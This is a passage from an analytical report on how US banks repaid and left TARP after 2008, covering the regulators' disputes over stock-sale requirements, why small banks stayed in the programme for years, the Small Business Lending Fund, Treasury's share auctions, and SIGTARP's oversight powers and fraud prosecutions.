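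Officials kept the guidance secret partly to protect Citigroup. Citigroup would not be eligible for the 1-for-2 option, and some at Treasury and the Fed feared that investors would see this as weakness. The secrecy also made the rule easier to bend, because investors and Congress could not hold regulators to a ratio they had never seen.

### Bank of America's eleven offers

Bank of America held $45 billion of TARP money, so under the 1-for-2 rule it had to sell $22.5 billion of common stock. On 4 November, the day after the guidance arrived, it proposed selling $9.25 billion. It made ten more proposals over the next four weeks, but none reached $22.5 billion. The bank suggested filling the gap by selling trust preferred securities and businesses, and by giving employees $1.7 billion of stock instead of cash bonuses.

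Bair dismissed asset sales and employee stock as "gimmicks". A bank that sells a profitable business gains capital once but loses the income the business would have earned. Employee stock absorbs losses as well as any other stock, as the Fed later pointed out, but regulators also wanted to see whether outside investors would buy the bank's shares, and employee stock does not show that.

On 20 November the FDIC learned that the Fed was about to accept an offer from Bank of America with only $14 billion of common stock. Bair wrote that the FDIC would have to oppose the offer and tell the bank so. She had no legal power to stop the deal, but Kenneth Lewis, the bank's chief executive, said the bank did not think it could leave TARP without her support.

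The agencies then argued over how much stock investors would buy. A sale of $22.5 billion would have been the largest in US history. Donald Kohn, the Fed's vice chairman, feared that an unsuccessful sale would amount to a vote of no confidence in the bank, and the OCC and Treasury thought it could shake the wider financial system. Bair told SIGTARP that this reasoning "just mystified" her, because a bank too weak to sell the stock was too weak to leave. She also worried that Treasury could not rescue the bank again, since its power to commit TARP money was due to expire at the end of the year. (Geithner extended that power on 9 December, the day Bank of America repaid.)

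Tarullo replied that the issue was the size of the market, not the strength of the bank. This was plausible, since investors may be unable to buy $22.5 billion of any company's stock in one week, but it was a reason to let the bank leave more slowly, which the guidance already allowed. By selling $19 billion of stock, Bank of America could have repaid $38 billion immediately and the remaining $7 billion later.

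The bank insisted on repaying everything at once. It said investors might read a partial repayment as a sign that regulators had found more bad loans, and Tarullo agreed that markets would see a bank as either tied to the government or free of it. The bank was looking for a new chief executive and said it needed to leave TARP to find one, so Bair offered to seek an agreement that would let it repay part of the money and escape the stricter pay rules for recipients of exceptional assistance. The bank had proposed something similar on 13 November, but by the end of the month it would accept only a full exit.

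The Fed approved Bank of America's eleventh proposal on 2 December, with the FDIC's agreement. The bank would sell $18.8 billion of stock to investors, issue $1.7 billion to employees and raise $4 billion by selling assets by the end of 2010. Two days later it sold $19.3 billion of stock. Bair said afterwards that investors had wanted more shares than the bank offered and that it "could've gotten the whole thing". Because the stock sale was larger than planned, the bank had to raise only $3 billion from asset sales. It finished doing so in November 2010, after the Fed had waived an interim deadline.

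### Wells Fargo, Citigroup and PNC

Regulators had worried that other banks would demand the same flexibility. Wells Fargo soon did, pointing out that not all of Bank of America's new capital had come from common stock. The table compares what four banks sold with what the 1-for-2 ratio implied.

| Bank | TARP money repaid | Date | Common stock at 1-for-2 | Common stock sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
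| Bank of America | $45.0 billion | 9 December 2009 | $22.5 billion | $19.3 billion |
| Wells Fargo | $25.0 billion | 23 December 2009 | $12.5 billion | $12.2 billion |
| Citigroup | $20.0 billion | 23 December 2009 | $10.0 billion | $17.6 billion |
| PNC | $7.6 billion | 10 February 2010 | $3.8 billion | $3.5 billion |

Wells Fargo had wanted to repay out of its profits in four instalments, to avoid diluting its shareholders. (If a company with 100 shares sells 25 more, the owner of one share goes from holding 1% of it to 0.8%.) It then tried to meet the 1-for-2 rule with $4.5 billion of stock that it planned to give the insurer Prudential Financial to settle a debt. The FDIC refused to count this, because a private deal does not show that the public will buy the shares. On 12 December Wells Fargo dropped the idea and more than doubled its planned public sale, to $10.4 billion. Demand was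 strong enough that the sale raised $12.2 billion, and the bank no longer had to sell any assets.

Citigroup faced a stricter requirement. The Fed wanted it to raise $23.1 billion, enough to replace every dollar of the $20 billion it was repaying and to make up for the end of the government's guarantee of its assets. Citigroup met part of this with employee stock and with $3.5 billion of "tangible equity units", a security that would turn mostly into common stock after three years. It also agreed to sell $2 of trust preferred securities for every $1 its offering fell short. The offering fell $900 million short, so Citigroup sold $2.3 billion of the securities in March 2010. Its chief executive, Vikram Pandit, complained that Wells Fargo had drawn away buyers by selling stock a day earlier.

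PNC relied on selling a subsidiary that provided services to investment funds. It asked for credit for both its $500 million profit on the sale and the removal of $1.1 billion of goodwill, the part of a purchase price that exceeds the fair value of what a company bought. Regulators exclude goodwill from capital. If a bank receives $10 in cash for a business it carries at $10, including $6 of goodwill, its regulatory capital rises by $6 even though it made no profit. No other bank had received credit for this, but regulators eventually allowed it.

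The FDIC had asked PNC to sell $4 billion of stock. It settled for $3 billion because Bair believed PNC had promised to sell another $450 million through an overallotment option, which lets the underwriters, the banks running a share sale, sell extra shares if demand is strong. But PNC did not control the option. Its share price dropped after the sale, and the underwriters did not use the option until 4 March 2010, three weeks after PNC repaid Treasury and one day before the option expired.

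### Did regulators give way too easily?

In its September 2011 audit, SIGTARP gave the regulators some credit, finding that their arguments with each other had led the banks to raise more and better capital. It found the FDIC by far the most persistent of the regulators. Bank of America sold more than twice as much stock as it had first offered.

The audit's main criticism was that regulators had abandoned a clear rule within weeks, which made their decisions "ad hoc and inconsistent". SIGTARP also thought regulators had arguably missed a chance to wait until each bank could meet the rule with common stock alone. Instead, they had switched from asking how much capital a bank needed to asking how much it could raise that month. SIGTARP also faulted Treasury for hurrying the banks. According to a letter with one of Wells Fargo's proposals, Treasury had asked the bank to repay, and Herbert Allison,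 who ran TARP, said his message to the remaining banks was "we want the money back as soon as you can do this".

Geithner defended the pressure as part of a "forceful strategy of raising capital early". He said the government could not make investors put money into a bank, but it could tell the bank to ask them. Treasury had worried that banks would otherwise keep the TARP money and repay it slowly out of profits to spare their shareholders. The strategy did produce private capital. The thirteen large banks that left by February 2010 sold about $81 billion of common stock in connection with their exits.

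This is a good argument for making banks sell stock before they could leave TARP, but a weaker one for relaxing the rule. The pay limits and stigma made banks desperate to leave, which gave regulators bargaining power. A bank willing to double its offer in four weeks might well have offered more if it had believed the Fed would wait.

The OCC called waiting the riskier choice, because investors might have lost interest in bank shares. Its acting head, John Walsh, added that the flexible approach had caused the banks no financial problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators bent TARP rules*. The shortfalls were also fairly small. Bank of America missed the target by $3.2 billion, and Wells Fargo and PNC by about $300 million each. Bank of America survived without the extra $3.2 billion of common stock, but it would have been useful in 2011, when the bank lost $8.8 billion in the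 second quarter alone and sold $5 billion of preferred stock to Warren Buffett in August.

In January 2010, Silvers, the Congressional Oversight Panel member who had doubted Citigroup's recovery, also objected to the repayments by Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Both banks had lower Tier 1 ratios after repaying than in mid-2009, when Treasury refused to let them leave TARP. He suspected that regulators now looked only at common equity, but he could not be sure because they had never disclosed their criteria. The panel had also repeatedly requested the formulas behind the stress tests without receiving them. Silvers feared that the repayments were "high stakes bets on continued economic and financial stability".

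Repayment freed the largest banks from TARP's conditions but did not end the implicit government guarantee, one of the main benefits of the rescue. The Congressional Oversight Panel warned in its January 2010 report that investors still expected the government to save these banks in another crisis. This belief let them raise money more cheaply than smaller rivals and encouraged them to take unreasonable risks.

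### How Citigroup left the Special Master

Citigroup's exit from the Special Master's jurisdiction was the strangest, because it had repaid less than half of its TARP money. It had received $25 billion through the ordinary Capital Purchase Program and $20 billion in its second rescue. Treasury counted only the second rescue and the guarantee of Citigroup's assets as exceptional assistance, so Citigroup left the jurisdiction when it repaid the $20 billion and gave up the guarantee on 23 December 2009. Treasury still owned about 27% of its common stock.

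This was because Treasury had defined exceptional assistance by the programme the money came from, not by how much of the company the government owned. The original $25 billion had come from an ordinary programme, so it still counted as ordinary assistance after Treasury exchanged it for common stock. The 1-for-2 rule did not apply to that stock either, because Citigroup was not buying it back and Treasury had to sell it to other investors.

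Silvers pointed out that Citigroup had become the only company where TARP held common stock but the Special Master did not control pay. Bair had worried that Citigroup's request to end the guarantee was "all about compensation", and Pandit later confirmed that escaping the pay restrictions was one of his reasons.

As part of the agreement, the FDIC obtained a concession under which the Federal Reserve would review the pay of Citigroup's 30 highest earners during 2010, in consultation with the FDIC and the OCC. Citigroup also remained under ARRA's general pay limits until Treasury sold its shares.

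### Pay, stigma or strength?

Fifty-two listed banks left TARP in 2009. *Escaping TARP* (Wilson and Wu, 2012) found that banks leaving that year tended to be larger and more profitable than those that stayed, with better capital ratios and fewer bad loans. Banks that raised private capital that year were also significantly more likely to leave.

The largest banks, the eight original TARP recipients, received $165 billion in all. Their common equity was weak at the end of 2008 compared with that of other TARP banks, but a year later all eight had at least partly left the program. They did so by selling stock, and Citigroup also converted preferred stock. Access to investors seems to have mattered more for them than their initial financial condition.

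Wilson and Wu report that banks with highly paid chief executives in 2008 were significantly more likely to leave early. But according to an earlier summary of the same paper, on Wilson's web page *Research on Bank Bailouts and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, early leavers paid their chief executives more, but the difference was no longer significant once the study took other characteristics into account. Because the finding changed between drafts, it is weak evidence on its own. Large banks also pay more and find it easier to sell stock, so high pay can go with early exit even if no bank leaves because of it.

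Of 263 listed banks approved for TARP money, 35 turned it down, and these tended to have higher-paid chief executives, according to a study of banks' decisions to join (Boston College, 2012). If pay limits put some banks off joining, they probably encouraged others to leave.

Bank of America and Citigroup, whose pay the Special Master controlled, pushed hardest for a full exit. Bank of America once offered to repay only $35 billion if Treasury ended its exceptional status. Wells Fargo and PNC faced only the ordinary pay limits and were at first content to take several months to leave. This suggests that strict pay limits made banks hurry, although Bank of America and Citigroup had also needed the largest rescues and had the most need to reassure investors.

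Stigma probably explains the final rush. On 24 November PNC planned to repay in the second quarter of 2010. On 17 December, three days after Wells Fargo and Citigroup announced their exits, it moved repayment up to the first quarter. The pay rules had not changed, but PNC was about to become one of the few large banks left in TARP. Pandit had been anxious about being left behind after Bank of America's announcement, and a Treasury official recalled that he did not want Citigroup to be the last bank in exceptional assistance.

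By then the strong banks had returned the money, so TARP no longer mixed strong and weak banks. Keeping the money now looked like a sign of weakness, and each departure made the remaining banks look weaker.

The banks, at least those with exceptional assistance, also had a financial reason to leave. Bank of America owed Treasury 5% a year on its first $25 billion and 8% on its next $20 billion, or $2.85 billion a year in total. For banks that paid only the 5% rate, Treasury's capital was fairly cheap, and replacing it by selling common stock was expensive.

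### Limits that outlived repayment

The warrants were not the only obligation that continued after a bank had repaid. Several pay rules also went on applying to the months the bank had spent in TARP. Norman and Strimaitis, two lawyers who advised banks on pay, describe these in *So, you thought you were done with TARP?*

- **Bonuses:** a bank could never pay a covered employee a bonus for time when the ban had applied. If it repaid on 30 June 2011, it could pay its best-paid employee a bonus for July to December of that year but not for January to June.
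- **Stock awards:** some employees joined the list of the best paid after receiving stock. The time they spent on the list did not count towards earning it, so an employee who was covered for one year would need six years to earn a five-year award.
- **Severance:** the ban still covered executives who had left before the bank repaid.
- **Tax:** the $500,000 limit on deducting an executive's pay still covered money the executive had earned under TARP, even if the bank paid it years later.
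- **Reporting:** after the end of the year in which it repaid, the bank had to certify that it had followed the rules up to the day it left.

The bar on bonuses mattered most, because it stopped a bank from making up for lost bonuses as soon as it left TARP. Norman and Strimaitis cite Geithner's letter of 16 February 2010 to Elizabeth Warren, chair of the Congressional Oversight Panel. Warren had written to him about executive pay on 24 December, the day after Wells Fargo and Citigroup repaid. On this reading of the rules, Wells Fargo's exit let its top staff earn bonuses for only the last eight days of 2009.

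The rule also gave executives a reason to leave quickly, because they permanently lost a month's bonus for every extra month their bank stayed in TARP. Wells Fargo's first plan would have kept it in the programme until the third quarter of 2010. By leaving in December 2009, it could pay its top staff bonuses covering at least six more months.

### Pay after exit

Once banks had repaid, they could set pay for future work much as they liked. Goldman Sachs, which left in June 2009, set aside $16.2 billion for pay and benefits that year, up from $10.9 billion in 2008, as its revenue roughly doubled. But it paid its 30 most senior executives their bonuses entirely in stock that they could not sell for five years. Lloyd Blankfein, its chief executive, received $9 million in this stock, compared with a bonus of nearly $68 million for 2007.

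Goldman made these choices while the public was still very angry about bankers' pay, and its long holding period resembled the Special Master's rules. The pay consultancy McLagan (2011) expected banks to have less to spend on pay anyway, because they had usually spent a steady share of their revenue on it and new regulation would reduce that revenue.

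## Why did small banks stay in TARP for years?

Most small banks stayed because they could not raise the money to repay. Few of them could sell stock to the public, and many had made bad property loans. Treasury still held investments in about 390 institutions on 30 September 2011, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Board, almost two years after Bank of America and Wells Fargo had left. It had just let 137 healthier banks refinance through a separate fund that did not limit pay. For the banks that remained, the dividend owed to Treasury would rise from 5% to 9% starting in late 2013. From 2012, Treasury auctioned its shares in 185 other banks, usually at a loss.

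### No way to raise capital

The Congressional Oversight Panel's *July Oversight Report* (2010) concluded that Treasury's "one-size-fits-all" terms had suited large banks much better than small ones. By then, 13 of the 17 largest recipients had repaid, but only 64 of the other 690 had repaid anything.

All of the largest banks had sold new stock before repaying. Of the 15 banks with less than $1 billion in assets that had left TARP, only two had done so. The other 13 used cash they already held, which regulators allowed if a bank would still have enough capital afterwards. A small bank without that spare capital usually had to stay in TARP.

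About half of the smaller banks still in the programme had no listed shares. Even listed banks struggled to attract large investors, who have to study and monitor a bank whether they invest $2 million or $200 million. SIGTARP's *TARP and SBLF* (2012) quotes industry experts saying that small banks looking for capital often start by passing "the hat around the board room table".

Property loans made the problem worse. Many small banks had lost car loans, mortgages and credit cards to bigger rivals, and had turned to lending on commercial property and construction. When the commercial property market collapsed, some banks that could once have repaid Treasury no longer could. Suppose a bank has $40 million of its own capital and $20 million from Treasury, and its regulator wants it to hold at least $40 million. It can repay immediately. If it waits and loses $15 million on property loans, repaying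 would leave it with only $25 million, so it must first raise $15 million from new investors.

Waiting had seemed sensible because a 5% dividend was cheap for capital in a recession. At 9%, a bank with $20 million of TARP money would pay Treasury $1.8 million a year instead of $1 million. If the $20 million equalled 3% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, those assets would total about $667 million. If the bank earned 0.5% on them, or $3.3 million a year, the dividend would take 54% of its profit instead of 30%.

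The panel compared the increase to the "teaser" rates that had drawn homebuyers into mortgages they could not afford later. A higher dividend gives a bank a reason to leave, but it also uses up profits the bank could have saved to repay Treasury. In October 2011 SIGTARP asked Treasury to consider renegotiating the terms for banks that could not get out in time. One bank later asked to keep the 5% rate for longer so that it could repay in full. Treasury refused and sold its shares in the bank at a loss of more than $2 million, according to SIGTARP.

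### Missed dividends and appointed directors

By mid-2010, 105 banks had missed at least one payment to Treasury. By March 2012, 163 of the 351 banks still in the programme were behind on payments totalling $306 million. Some had no choice, because regulators can forbid a weak bank to pay dividends.

After a bank missed three payments, Treasury monitored it more closely. After five, Treasury could ask to send an observer to board meetings, and several banks said no. After six, Treasury could appoint two directors, and the bank could not refuse them.

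Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues (2021), in *The Carrot and the Stick*, tested whether banks tried to avoid these directors. They tracked how the number of overdue dividend payments at each bank changed from one quarter to the next. The average would rise by 1 if every bank missed its next payment, and by less if some paid or caught up on old dividends.

| Payments already missed | Average rise in the next quarter |
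|---|---|
| One to three | 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Four | 0.64 |
| Five | 0.42 |
| Six | 0.77 |

Banks were therefore much more likely to pay when one more missed payment would have let Treasury appoint directors. After the sixth missed payment, they went back to missing payments about as often as before. No other penalty began at the sixth missed payment, so the prospect of Treasury appointing directors is the most likely explanation.

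Treasury rarely used its power to appoint directors. In March 2012, 95 banks had missed six or more payments, but Treasury had appointed directors at only nine. Treasury hired search firms to find candidates, which took time and money, and gave priority to banks in which it had invested more than $25 million. Mücke and colleagues count 162 banks that became eligible at some point, of which 16 received at least one director.

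At those 16 banks, profitability improved, the share of bad loans fell and chief executives' pay dropped, compared with similar banks in the programme. The 2021 draft concluded that the appointments "led to" better performance, but *The carrot and the stick*, the version published in 2024, says only that they "were associated with" it. The later wording is safer, because Treasury chose the 16 banks and some might have recovered anyway. Nothing in the results suggests that the government directors did the harm that the banks' managers may have feared.

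The threat to appoint directors seems to have mattered even though Treasury carried it out at only one eligible bank in ten. In 2013, Treasury announced that it would stop making these appointments. Pezone (2023), in a summary also titled *The Carrot and the Stick*, reports that banks with fewer than six missed payments then let their capital ratios fall, presumably because they needed a smaller cushion to keep paying dividends.

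The study's other test is less convincing. It found that banks eligible for Treasury directors began leaving faster after October 2012, when Citigroup's chairman forced out its chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Mücke and colleagues argue that Pandit's removal showed other chief executives what an unfriendly board could do. But Treasury had not chosen any of Citigroup's directors, and banks also had reason to hurry because the 9% dividend was only a year away.

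### The Small Business Lending Fund

Congress created the Small Business Lending Fund (SBLF) in September 2010, outside TARP, to get small banks to lend more to local firms. Treasury again bought stock in banks, but this time the dividend rate depended on their small-business lending. A bank that did not increase this lending paid 5%, the same as in TARP. An increase of 2.5% was enough to lower the rate, which could fall as low as 1%. On $20 million, a bank paying 1% instead of 5% would save $800,000 a year. Banks reported their own lending, and Treasury's Office of Inspector General audited samples of the reports.

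Banks could use the new money to repay TARP, which freed them from its limits on pay and its rules on luxury spending. Treasury accepted 137 of the 315 Capital Purchase Program banks that applied. Another 79 were ineligible because they were behind on their TARP dividends, and Treasury or the regulators rejected 74 after review. None of the 11 applicants from Georgia was accepted. The banks that left were therefore healthier, and only 4% of them had common equity below 7% of their risk-weighted assets, compared with 20% of those that stayed.

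In April 2013 SIGTARP published an audit of how much these banks had lent. Christy Romero, who by then ran SIGTARP, presented the results at a congressional hearing. The transcript is the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Broken Promises* (2013).

| Banks in the SBLF | Increase in small-business lending per SBLF dollar |
|---|---|
| 42 former TARP banks that received only enough to repay TARP | $0.25 |
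| All 137 former TARP banks | $1.13 |
| Banks that had not come from TARP | $3.45 |

Treasury officials had said that each dollar could support $8 to $10 of loans. Twenty-four of the former TARP banks had reduced their small-business lending by a combined $741 million while holding $500 million from the fund. At least two of these banks gave their chief executives raises of 40% or more.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the former TARP banks. They used 80% of their SBLF money to leave TARP, according to SIGTARP's *April 24 2013 Report to Congress* (2013), so only about $500 million of their $2.7 billion was new capital. Their lending rose by roughly $6 for each dollar of new capital, more than at the other banks. Neither figure shows how much of the lending the fund caused, since banks that already planned to grow had the most to gain from applying.

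SIGTARP's criticism of how Treasury had chosen the banks was better supported. Congress required each applicant to submit a plan for increasing its lending, and these plans were two pages long. Treasury and the regulators each thought the other was checking whether the plans were realistic. Treasury did not reject any bank for promising more than it could achieve.

Treasury did not send a witness to the hearing, though it had eight days' notice. It had already made its public case in *Treasury Announces $8.9 Billion Increase In Small Business Lending By Participants* (2013), a press release issued six days before the audit. Romero said that Treasury had also focused on the total increase in lending in its response to the audit, and that Treasury had refused to ask the lagging banks for new plans. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, noted that Congress had expressly let banks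 refinance their TARP money this way. He added that no bank had missed a payment to the fund and that Treasury expected a $50 million profit. These are good answers to the charge that Treasury had wasted the money, but they don't explain why the programme, which was meant to increase lending, included banks that cut it.

### The auctions

In May 2012 Treasury announced that it would sell its remaining bank shares to investors. By the end of 2014 it had auctioned its shares in 185 banks, at discounts of up to 90%. It lost $1.1 billion, including $251 million of unpaid dividends.

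An auction ended a bank's TARP pay limits, but the bank still owed the same amount, now to the buyers. Private funds bought 70% of the shares. A fund that bought $20 million of stock at a 20% discount would pay $16 million. At the 9% dividend rate, it would collect $1.8 million a year, a return of more than 11%, and it would gain another $4 million if the bank redeemed the stock in full.

The auctions gave the banks no new capital because the buyers paid Treasury, although Treasury said that the auctions would replace government support with private capital. SIGTARP complained that some investors had made quick profits at taxpayers' expense. In one case Treasury lost almost $3 million on a bank's shares. Eight months later the bank took out a loan and bought them back for nearly their full value, giving the investor a $1.6 million profit.

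SIGTARP argued that Treasury could have waited and collected the money itself. That is probably true of the banks that recovered quickly, but 74 of the 185 were not paying their dividends when Treasury sold, and waiting for those would have been risky. Treasury could have reduced the risk by asking regulators about each bank's health before selling, as SIGTARP had recommended. Treasury refused, saying that it would act as a passive investor and not use confidential information.

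The table shows what had happened to all 707 recipients by the end of 2014. Only 36% had repaid in full without refinancing through another government programme.

| Outcome | Banks |
|---|---|
| Repaid in full | 254 |
| Treasury auctioned its shares | 185 |
| Refinanced through the SBLF | 137 |
| Treasury sold its shares at a loss outside the auctions | 33 |
| The bank or its subsidiary failed | 32 |
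| Moved to a TARP programme for lenders in poorer communities | 28 |
| Merged with another bank | 4 |
| Still owed Treasury money | 34 |

The last few banks took much longer to leave. Pezone describes data on missed payments that run to October 2019, which suggests that at least one bank was still in the programme 11 years after it began.

### Long restrictions on the least dangerous banks

The Congressional Oversight Panel saw little sign that the 690 smaller TARP recipients, even together, could have caused a wider financial crisis. Yet hundreds of them remained under TARP's pay rules for years after JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs had left the program. Treasury and Congress had tied the rules to the government's investment rather than to the danger a bank posed, so the banks that had the most trouble raising money to repay the government stayed under the rules longest.

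The public gained little from this. By 2012 the main restrictions left at most listed banks were on pay. Freeport State Bank in Kansas had two offices and $23 million in assets, and at a bank that small the bonus ban covered only one person.

Excessive risk was also less of a problem at small banks. In a Federal Reserve paper that SIGTARP cites, Lamont Black and Lieu Hazelwood found that TARP banks with less than $2.5 billion in assets made fewer risky business loans than similar banks outside the programme, while larger TARP banks made riskier loans.

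SIGTARP argued that small banks stayed because regulators held them to strict standards after bending the rules for large ones. This is only partly convincing, because although regulators relaxed the 1-for-2 rule for Bank of America, they also let strong small banks repay from cash, while the largest banks had to sell stock. Treasury's willingness to negotiate differed more clearly between large and small banks. It exchanged or restructured its shares in only about 5% of the 707 banks, though it had done so for Citigroup within months.

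Restricting weak banks made sense, since a bank that cannot pay Treasury should not be paying its shareholders, but regulators already had the power to stop those payments. In March 2012 about a third of the banks still in the programme were under formal orders from their regulators. These orders could require a bank to cut back on property lending or have a consultant assess its managers. Regulators were also willing to close small banks that failed, while investors still expected the government to rescue the largest banks, which no longer had to follow TARP's rules.

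## What could the oversight bodies see, and what could they compel?

SIGTARP could demand almost any document about TARP, and its criminal investigations led to prison sentences for hundreds of people. The Congressional Oversight Panel could only ask questions and publish the answers. Neither could stop a payment, delay a bank's exit or make Treasury change a contract. They influenced Treasury most when Treasury would face the same decision again and had little reason to resist their advice, as with the warrant sales.

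### Two overseers with different powers

EESA created both bodies.

| | SIGTARP | Congressional Oversight Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | EESA, section 121 | EESA, section 125 |
| Leadership | One inspector general, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms | Five members, whom congressional leaders appoint |
| First head | Neil Barofsky, a federal prosecutor | Elizabeth Warren, a Harvard law professor |
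| Staff | 2 in December 2008, 140 by November 2010 | Much smaller |
| Subpoena power | Documents only | None |
| Criminal investigations | Yes | No |
| Regular reports | Quarterly, plus audits | Monthly |
| Closing date | After the government disposed of its last TARP asset | Six months after Treasury's power to make new TARP commitments expired |

SIGTARP had a right to see Treasury's TARP records. It could also subpoena documents from banks and other private firms, and a court could enforce those demands. It could not force anyone to answer questions. The Congressional Research Service's *The Special Inspector General for the Troubled Asset Relief Program (SIGTARP)* (2009) cites a Supreme Court ruling that inspectors general may subpoena documents but not witnesses.

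The panel depended on cooperation. By January 2010 it had repeatedly asked for the formulas behind the stress tests without getting them. Geithner took almost eight weeks to reply to Warren's letter about executive pay.

SIGTARP had stronger powers but started late. When Barofsky took office on 15 December 2008, he and a deputy were the whole staff, and Treasury had already committed all but about $15 billion of TARP's first $350 billion, according to *Neil Barofsky's SIG TARP* (Diamant 2011). In April 2009 Congress passed a law that made hiring easier, partly by letting retired federal auditors return to work without losing their pensions. SIGTARP's staff grew from 37 to 70 in three months. The law also let SIGTARP audit almost anything Treasury did under TARP and made it easier for its agents to get the power to carry guns and make arrests.

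SIGTARP needed approval from the White House budget office to survey TARP recipients, as federal agencies usually do before sending many people the same questions. In January 2009 the office gave emergency approval and then withdrew it within minutes, according to a letter from Senator Grassley that the Congressional Research Service describes. The office wanted SIGTARP to post the questions for public comment for 15 days first. It relented by 5 February, and SIGTARP began sending its letters.

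The panel closed in April 2011, two and a half years after Congress created it, because Treasury could no longer start new TARP programmes. At that point Treasury still owned stock in hundreds of banks, and the dividend on that stock would not rise to 9% for more than two years. SIGTARP lasted about 15 years because Congress had allowed it to operate for as long as the government held TARP assets.

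Congress did not repeat this for the special inspector general who oversaw pandemic relief, whose office expired in 2025. Government Executive (2025) reports that borrowers in one of the relief programmes had to repay 70% of their loans at about the time the office expired.

### Did SIGTARP answer to Treasury?

In the spring of 2009 SIGTARP asked Treasury for documents about AIG's bonuses. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, officials hesitated because they feared that handing over legal advice would waive attorney-client privilege, which keeps such advice confidential but can be lost if the client shares it with outsiders. If SIGTARP was part of Treasury, sharing the documents should have been safe, but SIGTARP might then also have had to take orders from the Treasury Secretary.

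Treasury eventually provided the documents, according to *TARP Enforcement* (2009), a summary by the law firm Willkie. But Treasury's acting general counsel, Bernard Knight, emailed Barofsky to say that Treasury would ask the Justice Department whether the Secretary could supervise SIGTARP. The email arrived just before SIGTARP was due to interview a Treasury lawyer about AIG. A Treasury spokesperson called the timing "entirely a coincidence", and Barofsky declined to say that the interview had prompted the request.

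For certain reasons, such as protecting national security, the Treasury Secretary can stop the department's regular inspector general from pursuing an audit. If Geithner had held similar power over SIGTARP, he might have been able to block an audit of what he and his staff had known about the bonuses.

Barofsky replied on 7 April by quoting Senator Max Baucus, who had designed SIGTARP to be "truly independent". In June Grassley (2009) wrote to Geithner that the claim of privilege was "specious". In August George Madison, President Obama's nominee for Treasury general counsel, said that SIGTARP was part of Treasury but that Treasury could not halt its audits (Senate Finance Committee, *Questions and answers between Sen. Grassley and George Madison*, 2009).

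Treasury withdrew its request in September without explanation. POGO, which campaigns for government accountability, reported in *Treasury Stands Down from Attempt to Challenge SIGTARP's Authority* that Barofsky called this an "acknowledgment" that he was not under the Secretary's supervision. That was his interpretation, and the Justice Department never ruled on the question. SIGTARP still published the audit in October, and Barofsky told Congress that Geithner was "ultimately responsible" for the New York Fed's failure to pass on what it knew about the bonuses.

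### What SIGTARP could read but not publish

For its September 2011 audit of the largest banks' exits, SIGTARP read internal emails and memos from several regulators. The Federal Reserve saw a draft and objected to a significant amount of the text. It argued that publication would violate the confidentiality of bank supervision and make banks less open with their supervisors. SIGTARP disagreed but removed some passages "out of an abundance of caution" and negotiated with the Fed over others.

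The Fed's concern is reasonable in general, because supervisors need banks to tell them about problems that would frighten investors. It is less convincing when applied to arguments among regulators about exits completed more than a year earlier. SIGTARP still published Bank of America's eleven offers and the FDIC's objections to them, so the main dispute became public. But outsiders cannot judge how much the missing passages mattered, and SIGTARP acknowledged that the cuts reduced the depth of the audit.

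The lack of records was probably a bigger obstacle. Treasury had no notes of its warrant negotiations, and the Special Master's office had not kept adequate data on market pay. SIGTARP also depended on the agencies to find the relevant emails for its exit audit. In its final report, the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) complained that Treasury had "flown blind" because it had never collected some of the data it needed to judge its programmes.

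### The Colonial Bank fraud

SIGTARP's best-known criminal case began with an application for TARP money. Colonial Bank, based in Alabama, was one of the 25 largest banks in the country. One of its customers was Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, a large mortgage lender in Florida whose chairman was Lee Farkas. The Department of Justice's *Former Chairman of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker Sentenced to 30 Years* (2011) explains how the fraud worked:

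1. From 2002, Taylor Bean overdrew its accounts at Colonial to cover its losses. Farkas and his accomplices, some of whom worked at the bank, moved money between accounts to hide this.
2. When the overdrafts passed $100 million, they had Colonial buy more than $1.5 billion of worthless mortgage assets from Taylor Bean. Some were loans that Taylor Bean had already sold to other investors, and others did not exist.
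3. They also took about $1.5 billion from Ocala Funding, a company Taylor Bean controlled, which borrowed from investors against mortgages.

In autumn 2008, Colonial's parent company applied for $570 million from the Capital Purchase Program. It won preliminary approval for $553 million, on condition that it first raise $300 million from private investors. When it announced the approval, its shares rose 54% in two hours, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

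Farkas and his accomplices put $25 million of Ocala Funding's money into an escrow account, which holds funds until a deal closes, and said it came from the investors Farkas claimed to have found. SIGTARP's investigators noticed suspicious activity around the application in 2009, and Colonial never received TARP money. Alabama's banking regulator seized the bank that August, and its failure cost the FDIC's insurance fund $4.2 billion.

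A jury convicted Farkas in April 2011, and a judge sentenced him to 30 years. Six others pleaded guilty and received sentences of between three months and eight years. Farkas served nine years, then won release in 2020 because he was vulnerable to the coronavirus, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Lee Farkas, convicted exec with Ocala's Taylor, Bean and Whitaker, released* (2020).

SIGTARP's press release, *Former Chairman of Taylor, Bean & Whitaker Sentenced to 30 Years* (2011), credits "swift action" by SIGTARP and other agencies with stopping the $553 million payment to Colonial. The Justice Department's release on the same day says only that Colonial did not receive the money. SIGTARP's account is plausible. Treasury would probably have lost most of the $553 million when the bank failed, and that sum was eleven times SIGTARP's initial budget of $50 million.

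The requirement to raise private capital also helped the investigation. Farkas invented investors to meet it, which gave investigators a specific claim to check before Treasury paid. He and his accomplices had hidden the rest of the fraud for more than six years.

### What SIGTARP's totals count

SIGTARP's *Letter from the Special Inspector General*, from its final quarterly report, counts 476 defendants whom the Justice Department and others prosecuted after SIGTARP investigations. Courts had not necessarily convicted all of them, but 328 went to prison, including 75 bankers. By July 2015, SIGTARP had counted 200 convictions, according to National Mortgage Professional's *SIGTARP Recovers $1.58 Billion to Date* (2015).

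The letter also claims recoveries of more than $11.4 billion. In mid-2015 the figure was $1.58 billion. The increase probably came mostly from settlements with large companies, since SIGTARP's investigations led to enforcement actions against 25 corporations and other entities, including many of the largest financial institutions. The $11.4 billion includes money that went to victims as well as to the government.

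SIGTARP's own share of the recoveries is also hard to determine, because it often worked with other agencies. The FBI, the tax authorities and three other inspectors general helped investigate Farkas. In 2020 SIGTARP said it had recovered 31 times what it cost. With recoveries of just over $11 billion, this implies a total cost of around $355 million. Even if SIGTARP deserved credit for only a tenth of the recoveries, it would have brought in about three times its cost.

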